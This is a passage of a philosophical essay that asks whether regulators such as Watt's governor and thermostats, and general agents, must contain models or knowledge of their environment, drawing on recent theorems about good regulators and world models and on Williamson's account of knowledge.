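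The philosopher Tim van Gelder used a much older example, James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running at a nearly constant speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing up and out, and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Van Gelder argued that the governor contains no representations and that thinking may work more like the governor than like a digital computer.

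His argument relied on the equation for the angle φ between each arm and the spindle:

d²φ/dt² = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − r dφ/dt

Here ω is the speed of the engine, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the length of an arm, and r a measure of friction. Together with an equation for the engine, this equation predicts how the whole machine behaves. Van Gelder thought the arms and the engine influence each other too continuously and subtly to be described in terms of representation.

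Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that people who explain cognition with such equations are mistaken to think that they can do without internal stand-ins for external things. He held that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the flywheel. The equation partly supports him. When the arms hang steadily away from the spindle, both derivatives are zero, which leaves

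cos φ = g / (l(nω)²)

so each speed has its own angle. If the arms are 30 centimetres long, they settle at about 48 degrees when the spindle makes 67 turns a minute, and at about 59 degrees when it makes 76. The valve also responds to the speed only through the arms, so the angle does work in the governor that the marks on a rock in orbit never do.

While the speed is changing, the angle also depends on the recent past, because the arms take time to move. Van Gelder had this sort of complication in mind, but it doesn't seem enough to refute Bechtel. A thermometer just brought in from the snow also lags behind the temperature of the room, and most people would still say it represents temperature, though inaccurately for the moment.

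Another philosopher, Anthony Chemero, asked what calling the angle a representation adds once we have the equations. McCarthy's experience with his thermostats suggests that it can help us find faults. If an engine is racing while the governor's arms hang low, an engineer who thinks of the angle as a reading of the speed will suspect a jammed hinge or a slipping belt. Baltieri and two colleagues (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, also described the governor as making predictions, using active inference, a theory of the brain. They valued the framework as a mathematical tool for modelling.

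But even if Bechtel is right, the governor has a representation, not a model like the navigator's chart. The navigator can try out a course on the chart before sailing it. The governor's arms indicate roughly how fast the engine is running now, but the governor can't use them to find out what would happen if the load doubled.

The internal model principle applies only to exact regulation, so the governor is not a counterexample to it either. A heavier load requires more steam, so the valve has to stay wider open. The arms must then hang lower, which they do only when the engine runs more slowly. The governor therefore keeps the speed within a range but does not restore it exactly.

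### The 2025 theorem

Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that covers the governor, the cart and almost any other system that keeps something within acceptable limits. The theorem does not require the regulator to be exact, to be optimal or to observe everything. It assumes that time passes in discrete steps and that nothing happens by chance, and they say that extending it to chance events is not straightforward.

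Let x be the regulator's internal state and y the state of its environment. At each step, the regulator performs an action a(x), which depends only on x. The environment moves to a new state y′ and produces a sensor reading s, where (y′, s) = e(y, a(x)). The regulator then moves to a new internal state, u(x, s).

The *good set* G contains the acceptable pairs (x, y). Because G consists of pairs, the theorem applies both to an animal that regulates its own temperature and to a thermostat that regulates a room. A *regulating set* Q is a non-empty subset of G such that if (x, y) is in Q, the next pair is too. Virgo and colleagues call something a good regulator if it has a regulating set. A good regulator therefore has to succeed from some starting points but may fail from all the others.

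The regulating set gives the regulator a *belief map*:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in Q}

Virgo and colleagues interpret a regulator in state x as believing that the environment's current state is in ψ(x). Fagin and colleagues used the same kind of possibility set to define knowledge, but theirs covers every situation that could arise, while ψ(x) covers only those in the regulating set Q. As long as the whole system is in Q, the environment's actual state is in ψ(x), so the beliefs are true. If the system is outside Q, they may be false, which is a reason to call them beliefs rather than knowledge.

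To justify that word, the beliefs should also change sensibly as readings come in. Imagine a person who knows only that the environment is in one of the states in a set B. She performs the action a and receives the reading s. If she knows how the environment works, she can deduce that its new state is in

update(B, a, s) = {y′ : e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B}

Virgo and colleagues require the regulator's beliefs to include everything that she would still consider possible:

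update(ψ(x), a(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)) for every x and s

The new beliefs may include other states as well, because a person is free to forget details that she no longer needs.

To prove that a good regulator satisfies this condition, take any environment state y in ψ(x), so that (x, y) is in Q. Suppose that in one step the environment moves to y′, the reading is s, and the regulator moves to u(x, s). Since the dynamics never leave Q, the pair (u(x, s), y′) is also in Q, so y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). The states y′ that can arise in this way from any y in ψ(x), with the reading s, are exactly those in update(ψ(x), a(x), s), so ψ(u(x, s)) contains all of that set. The same steps work in reverse, so the dynamics never leave a set of pairs if and only if the set's belief map updates properly.

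The goal G similarly gives, for each regulator state x, the set of acceptable environment states, φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G}. Since Q is part of G, ψ(x) is always part of φ(x), so the regulator always believes that things are acceptable. Conversely, if a system's beliefs update properly, always lie within φ(x), and in at least one state allow some state of the environment, then the pairs they allow form a regulating set. A system is therefore a good regulator if and only if it has beliefs of this kind.

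Rosenschein and Kaelbling's compiler built circuits to satisfy an updating rule much like this one, but its designer had to supply the facts about the environment. The new theorem shows that any regulator satisfies such a rule, even if nobody designed it to. Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs depend partly on what the observer chooses to treat as the agent, its goal and its regulating set.

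### The doorstop and the detective

The theorem applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and succeeds as long as the door stays open. Its belief map assigns the whole regulating set to that state. On this interpretation, the doorstop believes that the world is in one of the states from which the door will stay open, and at each step it concludes that this must still be true. The world and the set of states in which the doorstop works may both be very complicated, but that makes no difference to the doorstop. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously.

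Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who looks for clues and talks to witnesses until only one suspect is left. Her internal state changes with what she finds out, each change rules out some possibilities, and what she does next depends on which possibilities remain. The beliefs the theorem assigns to her should match what she knows about the case. The difference, they say, is that the detective is closely "intertwined" with her environment. Many systems fall somewhere between the two, including Braitenberg's vehicles, which respond to the world but also rely on it to produce much of their behavior.

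Under the new theorem, every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial, as it is in the apparent counterexamples. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice Conant and Ashby drew from their own theorem, that a designer should always start by building a model. The new theorem supports the universal view only if a doorstop's trivial beliefs count as knowledge. If knowledge requires non-trivial beliefs, some effective regulators have no knowledge, as the graded view holds.

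Virgo and colleagues say that much more remains to be worked out about being intertwined and about triviality. Baltieri and colleagues do define triviality for their related notion of a model. They call a model trivial if it and the rest of the system run independently, so that knowing the model's state gives you no information about the rest. This definition fits the doorstop well enough, but other cases are harder.

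### Two heaters

Suppose a room warms by one degree at each step when its heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The good temperatures are 20 and 21. One heater has a thermostat that reads the temperature at the end of each step and turns the heater on at 20 or below and off at 21 or above. Another heater runs on clockwork, has no sensor, and alternates between on and off.

If either heater starts on with the room at 20, the room warms to 21 and the heater goes off. The room then cools to 20 and the heater comes on again. Both heaters therefore have the regulating set {(on, 20), (off, 21)}. Neither has another, because a heater that is on at 21 takes the room to 22, and one that is off at 20 lets it fall to 19. So an observer can't tell the heaters apart by choosing a different regulating set.

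The two heaters therefore have the same belief map. When either heater is on, it believes that the room is at 20, and when it is off, that the room is at 21. The clockwork heater has no sensor, but its beliefs still update properly because a step of heating from 20 can only bring the room to 21, which is what the heater believes once it has gone off.

But if both heaters start on with the room at 17, they behave very differently:

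| Step | Thermostat | Clockwork heater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | on, 17 | on, 17 |
| 1 | on, 18 | off, 18 |
| 2 | on, 19 | on, 17 |
| 3 | on, 20 | off, 18 |
| 4 | off, 21 | on, 17 |
| 5 | on, 20 | off, 18 |

The thermostat reaches the good range after three steps and stays there, while the clockwork heater alternates between 17 and 18 forever. Only the thermostat is goal-directed in the sense that it brings about its outcome from many starting points, but the theorem does not imply that it has any belief the clockwork heater lacks.

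The updating condition doesn't capture the difference because it constrains only readings that the system's beliefs allow. At 17 with the heater on, the thermostat supposedly believes that the room is at 20. Heating a room from 20 gives 21, so the next reading, 18, should be impossible. No state of the environment fits both the belief and the reading, so the set of updated possibilities is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the condition is met whatever the thermostat does next. The thermostat could have switched off at 18 and let the room freeze without violating the condition, so the theorem doesn't depend on its useful response to that reading.

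The clockwork heater's beliefs aren't trivial like the doorstop's either. They differ between its two states, and in each state they specify the exact temperature. Baltieri and colleagues' definition of a trivial model doesn't apply, because the heater warms the room and so the two don't run independently. But the room doesn't influence the heater, so a definition of being intertwined would have to require influence in both directions.

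A defender of the theorem could compare the clockwork heater to a ship's chronometer. A navigator sets the chronometer in port, and it keeps Greenwich time for months without any signal from Greenwich. If the chronometer carries information about the time, a clockwork heater started at the right moment carries information about the temperature. This is a fair reply, but the heater's success then depends entirely on how it started. If both heaters start switched on with the room at 21, the room with the thermostat overshoots to 22 and returns to the good range one step later, while the room with the clockwork heater alternates between 21 and 22 forever. In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's terms, the clockwork heater relies on stored information and the thermostat on observed information.

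The internal model principle excludes the clockwork heater because it requires the system to reach the good states from every starting point. But once the thermostat has reached those states, it too only alternates between on and off, so its internal model under the principle would be the clockwork heater's routine. Similarly, Baltieri and colleagues found that whenever the principle yields a model, we can interpret the controller as having beliefs that track the world but never depend on what it observes.

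The argument behind the 2025 theorem can still distinguish the two heaters if we apply it more widely. The equivalence between belief maps that update properly and sets that the dynamics never leave holds for any set of pairs, including those outside the good range. Suppose we count every situation that can arise after a heater starts on with the room anywhere from 17 to 20. When either heater is on, the room may be at any of those four temperatures. When the thermostat is off, the room must be at 21, but when the clockwork heater is off, the room may be at 18, 19, 20 or 21. Because the thermostat responds to its readings, its off state rules out three temperatures that the clockwork heater's off state allows.

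## How much of the world a general agent must have learned

A heater pursues one goal for as long as it works. Wentworth's harbour pilot didn't know which ship would be waiting in the morning, so she had to record everything she learned about the sandbar from her soundings. This suggests that having to cope with many different goals forces a system to have a model. In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind, which also gives figures for how accurate the model must be.

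They use *world model* to mean an approximation of the environment's *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each possible next state after each action in each state. They had to be specific because people have also used the term for video generators, learned simulators and several other things (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*).

### Goals, failures and errors

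Suppose a ferry runs between a few harbours. Each harbour is a state, and the skipper's actions include taking the inner or outer passage. When she leaves the mainland by the inner passage, she reaches the island three times in ten. The other seven times, the current carries her to some other harbour. In symbols, P_ss′(a) = 0.3, where s is the mainland, a is taking the inner passage and s′ is the island.

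The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent always sees which state it is in. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover environments where something irreversible can happen, such as a ferry sinking.

The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states or to take one of a set of actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is called the goal depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine by a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

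The agent is a policy that chooses one definite action for every goal and history. If its failure rate is δ, then for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. For example, if the best policy would reach a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must reach it with probability at least 0.72.

According to the theorem, anyone who can find out what such an agent would do can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

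|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5 and a depth of 101, the error is at most about 0.07 if the failure rate is 0.1, and at most about 0.22 if it is 0.9. Greater depth can make up for more frequent failure. At a depth of 1,001, the error is at most about 0.07 even with a failure rate of 0.9.

The agent may still know nothing about rare events. If a transition has probability 0.01, the error limit at depth 101 and failure rate 0.1 is about 0.015. That is larger than the probability, so the agent could behave as if the event never happens.

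The paper also gives an error scaling of δ/√n + 1/n for small δ and large n. The appendix derives this formula by approximating a binomial distribution with a normal curve, which requires δ² to be small and the number of attempts times P(1 − P) to be large. With the constants included, the formula gives an error of about 0.065 for the 0.5 transition at depth 101 and failure rate 0.1, only slightly below the general bound of 0.07. At depth 10,001 it gives about 0.001, compared with about 0.007 for the general bound. The formula therefore applies to very competent agents with very long goals, and only the general bound holds for all values of δ and n.

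### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on how often an action will succeed. Suppose the skipper must either hoist a blue flag and then take the inner passage from the mainland ten times, reaching the island at most k times, or hoist a red flag and then take it ten times, reaching the island more than k times. Between attempts, she may return to the mainland by any route and take as long as she likes. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 whatever she does in between, so she can't improve her odds once the flag is up.

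| k | Chance of at most k arrivals | Chance of more than k | Better flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Blue |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Blue |

An optimal skipper switches from red to blue at k = 3. An observer who sees only her flags can divide 3 by the ten attempts to estimate the probability as 0.3. She would switch at the same k for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, so a closer estimate requires bets on more attempts. Ten attempts give a goal depth of 21, because the flag is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two, starting the crossing and ending up in the right place.

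We learn less from a skipper who sometimes fails. With a failure rate of 0.1, she can hoist the worse flag only when its chance of success is at least nine-tenths of the better flag's, so she must still switch at 3. With a failure rate of 0.5, she might switch anywhere from 2 to 4, and with a rate of 0.9, anywhere from 1 to 5.

In general, let X be the number of successes in m attempts and k* the value at which the agent switches. The failure rate guarantees that X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely X is to fall far from its average mP, then gives

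|k* − mP| ≤ √( mP(1 − P) / (1 − δ) )

Dividing by m and substituting a depth of n = 2m + 1 gives the error bound in the theorem. An observer who repeats the procedure for every state, action and outcome can recover all the transition probabilities.

### Does the premise assume the conclusion?

One might object that these goals are just questions about probability, so an agent that does well at them obviously knows the probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem and came close to saying this about one of the extensions, in which the agent can move at random after its first action and only has to understand how to calculate which alternative is likelier.

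The argument is not circular, though, because you could measure how often the agent fails without any idea of what it knows. Choosing between uncertain alternatives is also common in ordinary tasks. The maintenance robot, for example, has to weigh its chance of completing the repair against its chance of finding the engineer.

But one such choice shows only which alternative is more likely. To estimate a probability, the observer needs a series of choices, with the threshold k changed slightly each time. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only a small set of these goals, even though they state the theorem for agents that are competent at all of them. This makes the theorem stronger, but it also shows that the proof depends entirely on competence at betting. If an agent ran every ordinary errand perfectly but bet badly on repeated crossings, the theorem wouldn't apply to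 it.

The agent must also be competent from its first action. A skipper who doesn't know the passage has to hoist a flag before she can make any trial crossings, even if a few days of them would teach her its odds. She may therefore have a high failure rate, although many people would call her a capable sailor. Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal might have to succeed without repeated attempts because failure could kill it. That risk would be a good reason for the animal to need a model in advance, but it would also violate the assumption that the agent can always return to where it was.

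This helps clarify the disagreement with Brooks, who thought a robot could use the world as its own best model. The skipper can look around to see which harbour she is in, which the theorem allows, but looking won't tell her how many of the next ten crossings will succeed.

The word "learned" is slightly stronger than the proof supports. The proof constrains the agent's policy but not how the policy came about, so a designer or natural selection could have supplied everything the agent knows about the passage.

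### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also studied *myopic* goals, which require the agent to reach one of a set of states immediately after its first action. They proved that an agent can be optimal for every such goal even though its choices can't be used to narrow down any single transition probability.

Even if the skipper always makes the best choice for such goals, her choices can't rule out any value from 0 to 1 for her chance of reaching the island by the inner passage. For each value, there is a possible world in which the chance has that value and all her actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal in that world, so her choices are consistent with it.

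She may still know quite a lot. If she takes the inner passage whenever she wants to be at the island, an observer who knows that she is optimal can infer that no other action is more likely to get her there. The observer can't tell whether the passages succeed with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 or of 0.9 and 0.8. By Moses's principle, if she could never have made this choice where another action was better, she knows that the inner passage is at least as good. She has comparative knowledge without a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. Defenders of the universal view can therefore accept this theorem if they require only some knowledge, but not if they require a predictive model.

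A thermostat is narrower still, because it has only one goal. It needs no model under this theorem or the previous one.

### The experiment

To test their procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. They estimated the transition probabilities from each agent's choices, using a simpler set of bets than the one in the proof.

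More experienced agents could handle deeper goals, and their choices revealed more accurate models. The models' average error fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth at which an agent could keep its average failure rate down to 0.04. All the agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. In practice, though, a low average failure rate was enough for an agent's choices to reveal an accurate model.

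Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved that if an agent has a low average failure rate over a set of such bets, the average error of the recovered probabilities is also low. One part of the upper limit on this error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of attempts, and another part is proportional to the average failure rate.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether agents need models. Each agent explicitly estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates. The procedure used only the agent's choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model. Brooks's view concerns agents not built around a model, and Richens and colleagues didn't test any.

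The detailed results fit this reading. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, and then hardly changed up to depth 600. By then, the procedure was presumably recovering the agents' own estimates almost exactly, so most of the remaining error was in those estimates.

### Changed environments and causes

Richens and Everitt had proved a related result in 2024. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the condition more exactly as low regret (a small shortfall from the best possible performance) across a family of interventions on the process that generates the data. It also credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the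 result to sequences of decisions.

Suppose a harbour has a bell that rings automatically in fog. An agent knows, for each of its actions, the probability that tomorrow will be foggy with the bell ringing, or clear with the bell silent. This is enough to plan for any goal in the harbour as it stands, whether the agent thinks fog rings the bell or the bell brings the fog. But if somebody disconnects the bell, an agent that believes the bell brings the fog will expect clear weather. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

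Transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge, because they describe the effects of the agent's own actions, but Nayebi shows that they don't generally settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose each passage gets the ferry to the island half the time, and today the skipper took the inner one and failed. If the same wind closes both passages, she would have failed by the outer one too. If the wind that closes one always opens the other, she would have succeeded. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so even perfect performance on bets about one passage at a time doesn't show that she knows which case is true.

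### Agents that toss coins

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes removed this assumption for agents with a failure rate below one half. The limit on the error still falls as one over the square root of the depth, but it is higher. It is about 0.12 instead of 0.07 for a transition with probability 0.5, at depth 101 and failure rate 0.1.

The failure rate has to be below one half because an agent can achieve one half by tossing a coin. Suppose the skipper chooses her flag this way and then makes her crossings. Exactly one of the two outcomes will occur, so her flag will be right half the time. Even the best skipper can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tossing skipper does at least half as well at any depth, even if she has no idea how often the inner passage works.

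For agents that never act at random, the original theorem gave a small error even at a failure rate of 0.9, if the goals were deep enough. An agent that is allowed to toss coins can do much better than that on these two-way bets without any relevant knowledge. Goals with more alternatives might reveal that the agent is tossing coins, and Cifuentes attributes the condition to the proof's reliance on two-way choices. Still, tossing a coin substitutes for knowledge here, much as the smith's third treatment did.

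Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most three arrivals in ten, or more than three" covers all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures, whereas Cifuentes used goals that permit only two sequences, one all successes and the other all failures.

For example, the skipper might have to choose between reaching the island on one attempt and missing it on each of several attempts. Her chance of missing it three times in a row is 0.7³, or about 0.34, which is higher than her 0.3 chance of reaching it once. Her chance of missing it four times in a row is only about 0.24. She therefore prefers three misses to one success, and one success to four misses. We can infer from these two choices that her chance of reaching the island on one attempt is between about 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than the ten-crossing bets gave.

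For agents that don't act at random and have a failure rate below one half, the error with these goals falls as log n / n, which is faster than 1/√n. So even an agent that is competent only at this much smaller class of goals must encode an accurate model in its choices.

### Agents that cannot see where they are

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't fully observe the state of the environment. Cifuentes proved that the result for randomised agents still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent.

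This result is less impressive than it sounds. A blindfolded skipper who wanders at random will sooner or later have taken the inner passage from the mainland ten times. There is no time limit, and the goal concerns where she really is, so she can achieve it without finding out that she has. Her only real decision is which flag to hoist at the start. If the goals concerned what she observes, she wouldn't need to know the true probabilities, because in a world where everything looks alike, those probabilities would make no difference. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the skipper had to hurry.

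Nayebi used goals about future observations instead, and asked what the agent must remember. Suppose a ship's pilot is in fog at slack water, when the tide is about to turn, and can't see whether it is high or low. She has to bet on whether the water over the sandbar will be deeper in two hours. The chance that it will be deeper is 0.9 if the tide has been falling and 0.1 if it has been rising. If both cases are equally common and she doesn't remember which way the tide was moving, her average failure rate on this bet is at least 0.44, however she bets. If she does better, her memory must distinguish the two cases.

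Bets like this show only that she thinks deeper water is more likely than not, whether her probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi proved that such bets can't generally recover the probabilities, even when the agent is optimal. The probabilities become recoverable if the agent must also choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. With ten different tickets and an agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error is at most about 0.05.

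This brings the formal results closer to Wentworth's pilot and her notes, and it shows how much the conclusions depend on the test. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this sort can show that an agent must separate internal states that its goals never test. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* takes a similar approach and studies an agent that sees only its own history, so whatever it knows about the world must be in its memory.

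### Uneven competence

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct criticism in *World Models in Pieces*, objecting to the assumption that an agent is about equally competent at all goals. They study imperfect agents whose actions are determined by the goal and the present state alone. They prove that for any such agent and any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

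Suppose the skipper believes that the inner passage succeeds with probability 0.35, when the true probability is 0.3. In bets on ten crossings, she makes the same choices as someone who knows the truth. But if the bet is whether she will reach the island more than 325 times in 1,000 crossings, she expects to reach it about 350 times and hoists the red flag. Her chance of winning the bet is then about 0.04, and with the blue flag it would have been about 0.96. The error that made no difference at a depth of 21 produces a failure rate of about 0.96 at a depth of 2,001.

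This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem, which assumes competence only up to a fixed depth. But they also say that an agent with a high failure rate must have a highly accurate model if it achieves goals over a long enough horizon. Among the agents that Lu and colleagues consider, only perfect ones keep the failure rate below 1 at every depth, so this long-horizon limit doesn't apply to any of the imperfect ones.

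Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below one half, they can bound the error for that transition but not for the others. Their bound falls faster with depth than the original one but does not approach zero. For a transition with probability 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, it never goes below about 0.03. To certify a transition, the examiner must already know its probability or have a good estimate of it, so the method is better for auditing an agent in a known environment than for learning about the world from an agent that knows more than its examiner.

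They also tried the method in a maze with 625 states, using an agent that planned with an incomplete model. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. A single failure rate would not have shown that the agent knew some parts of the maze accurately and others poorly.

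### What it means to contain a model

These theorems are the best support so far for the universal view, but they apply only to agents with broad competence. Such an agent can't be good at deep goals of every kind unless its policy contains accurate information about how the world responds to its actions. The amount of information varies with the depth of the goals, the failure rate and the transitions that matter, which fits the graded view. The graded view also claims that some effective systems have no knowledge, and this is most plausible for devices that have one goal or need to look only one step ahead.

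Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's policy encodes a model of the world, but not that the agent uses this model for planning or anything else. They also decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

This caution is necessary because an autopilot could pass every test the proof requires by using a simple table, without ever predicting anything. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If the autopilot has to bet on 50 attempts at each, it needs about 50 flag choices per combination, or 100,000 in all, which would fit easily in a phone's memory. It could look up the right flag and then wander at random until it had made its 50 attempts.

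But each row of the table would switch once from red to blue, at a place that differs from row to row, and the place of the switch is a clumsy way of recording the transition probability. That probability controls what the autopilot does, and an observer can read it from every agent the theorem covers by the same short procedure. The autopilot still can't use it to work out the result of a plan that isn't in the table, as a navigator can with a chart.

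## Whether a graded or observer-dependent property can be fundamental

Knowledge comes in very different amounts. The autopilot's table contains a great deal of accurate information about the passages, while a doorstop's single state contains none about the door. This variation may not prevent knowledge from being fundamental, since temperature also has degrees and physics could hardly do without it.

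### Temperature and baldness

When two bodies touch, heat flows from the hotter to the colder, whatever they consist of. A copper pan and a bucket of sea water have little in common at the level of atoms, but if both are at 40 degrees, neither warms the other. Physicists define temperature T by

1/T = dS/dE

where dS is the rise in a body's entropy when it gains a little energy dE and its volume and contents stay the same. Heat flows to the colder body because the energy raises that body's entropy by more than it lowers the hotter one's.

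Temperature is therefore reducible, and not everything has one. A single atom has no temperature in the ordinary sense, but a brick does, and there is no exact number of atoms at which temperature appears. Temperature is fundamental only in the sense that many explanations depend on it.

Baldness also has degrees and a vague boundary, but no explanation needs it. A man with little hair sunburns easily, and the density of hair on each part of his scalp explains where. Once we know the density, calling him bald adds no information. Temperature, by contrast, is a single number that lets us predict which way heat will flow without knowing what every atom is doing. The atomic details differ from body to body, but the laws hold in terms of temperature.

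So a property can be fundamental in this sense even if it comes in degrees or the word for it is vague. "Hot" is about as vague as "bald", but it refers to part of the temperature scale, which physicists use routinely. "Knows" might be vague in the same harmless way.

A better reason for doubt is that temperature puts all bodies in a single order, while the measures of knowledge in earlier sections don't produce one. If a thermometer gives the same reading in the pan and the bucket, no heat will flow between them. But a smith and a mine owner would disagree about which of two papers is worth more. Knowledge can still be useful in explanations. Biologists explain a great deal by fitness, although thick fur raises an animal's fitness in the Arctic and lowers it in the Sahara. But the lack of a single order suggests that "how much does this system know?" has no single answer until somebody specifies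 what the knowledge is about or what it is for.

### Does knowing come in degrees?

Many philosophers would also reject the premise that knowledge has degrees. Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), pointed out that "know" doesn't behave like verbs for things that have degrees, such as "regret". We can say that a captain regrets very much that she sold her boat, but not that she knows very much that she sold it. We can also say "She knows very well that the tide has turned", but Stanley concluded that "very well" adds emphasis here rather than indicating a degree of knowledge. His evidence was that "Do you know very well that the tide has turned?" is an odd question, while "Do you like sailing very much?" is not.

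Stephen Hetherington took the opposite view in *Good Knowledge, Bad Knowledge* (2001), arguing that one person can know a fact better than another person does. Suppose one sailor knows from a chart that a reef lies to the north, and another has the same chart, has taken soundings and can see a wreck on the reef. Most philosophers would say that both know the reef is there and the second has better evidence, but Hetherington would say that the second knows it better. He even allows that someone in a Gettier case has knowledge, though of a poor grade, and few other philosophers accept this.

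This disagreement is partly about words. Both sides agree that the second sailor has better evidence, but they disagree about whether to count the improvement as part of her knowledge. Stanley's examples show how English speakers use the verb "know", which is some evidence about the concept but rather little about what goes on inside a sailor or a thermostat.

Knowing *how* does seem to have degrees, since one sailor can know how to tie a bowline better than another. Gilbert Ryle used this contrast to argue that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts. Carlotta Pavese replied in *Know-How and Gradability* (2017) that knowledge of facts also has degrees when it answers a question. A harbourmaster may partly know which ships are in port, or know a better answer than the pilot does. These degrees apply to the answer as a whole rather than to each fact in it. If the harbourmaster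 knows about three of the four ships in port, her answer is incomplete, but that doesn't make her knowledge of each of the three facts partial.

Possibility sets work this way. A sailor with the smudged slip does not know that the sextant is in locker 5, but she has two of the three bits she needs to know *where* it is. Stanley can therefore be right about "knows that" while the graded view is right that one system knows more than another.

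### Knowledge as an unanalysable state

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that knowledge is fundamental in a sense unrelated to degrees. In *Précis of Knowledge and its limits*, Williamson (2005) describes it as "a fundamental kind of mental state" that is sensitive to the knower's environment. He thinks we shouldn't explain knowledge as belief plus something else. He also explains that knowing, like seeing or remembering that something is so, is *factive*, meaning that you can know something only if it is true.

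One objection is that the truth of a belief is a fact about the world, not about anyone's mind. On that view, the navigator's mental state is her belief that the channel is clear, and whether it is knowledge depends partly on the channel. Williamson replies that knowledge is a *prime* condition. As Drayson explains in *Extended minds and prime mental conditions*, a prime condition can't be broken down into one condition purely internal to the subject and another purely external.

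The long failure to repair the definition of knowledge after Gettier fits this view but gives it only weak support. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, recalls that even as a student he saw no reason to expect an analysis of "know", "cause" or "mean". He says that so many words probably lack an analysis that being unanalysable could not by itself make knowledge the right starting point for a theory. He also needed cases where nothing else could replace knowledge.

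One such case came from his research on telling things apart. To discriminate between two spars by length is to come to know that their lengths differ. You therefore can't discriminate between them if, for all you know, they are equally long. If l(x) is the length of x and ◊ means "is compatible with what is known", this condition is

◊[l(x) = l(y)]

If the spars are equal, nobody can discriminate between them, though someone might have the illusion of doing so. The formula gives this result because only truths can be known, and no truth is incompatible with another. It no longer does so if ◊ means "is compatible with what is rationally believed". A carpenter whose tape has stretched may rationally believe that two equal spars differ, and their being equal is then incompatible with his beliefs. Williamson could have added a requirement that the beliefs be true, but he regarded having to add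 such requirements as a warning sign.

The argument shows that the theory needs something factive, but not that it has to be a mental state. A possibility set is also factive, because it contains the actual situation, and a lamp switch can have one.

### The burglar

Williamson's best-known example, which Drayson recounts in detail, concerns action. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although the risk of being caught rises the longer he stays. Williamson argues that he stayed because he knew there was a diamond in the house. If he had merely believed it, he might have changed his mind, even if the belief was true. Suppose he believed the diamond was in the house only because he believed it was under the bed, when it was in a cupboard. After looking under the bed, he would probably have gone home.

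Someone could try to replace "knew" with a complete physical description of the burglar and his surroundings, which would guarantee that he knew. Williamson accepts that this would explain the search just as accurately but says it would be less general. For example, the description would include the neurons that moved the burglar's eyes, and he would have kept searching even if those had been slightly different.

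By Drayson's measures, an explanation is accurate if the behaviour is likely when the explanation holds, and general if the behaviour is unlikely when it doesn't. These measures also help to state the main objection, which *Reply to Holmen on Williamson* (2009) makes with a physical duplicate of the burglar. The duplicate has the same conviction and searches in the same way, but a very improbable quantum event has made his belief false. He therefore doesn't know that there is a diamond, but this makes no difference to what he does.

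Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 burglars each believe there is a diamond in the house they have entered.

| What the burglar has | Burglars | Search all night |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 40 | 36 |
| True belief, based on a wrong hiding place | 30 | 6 |
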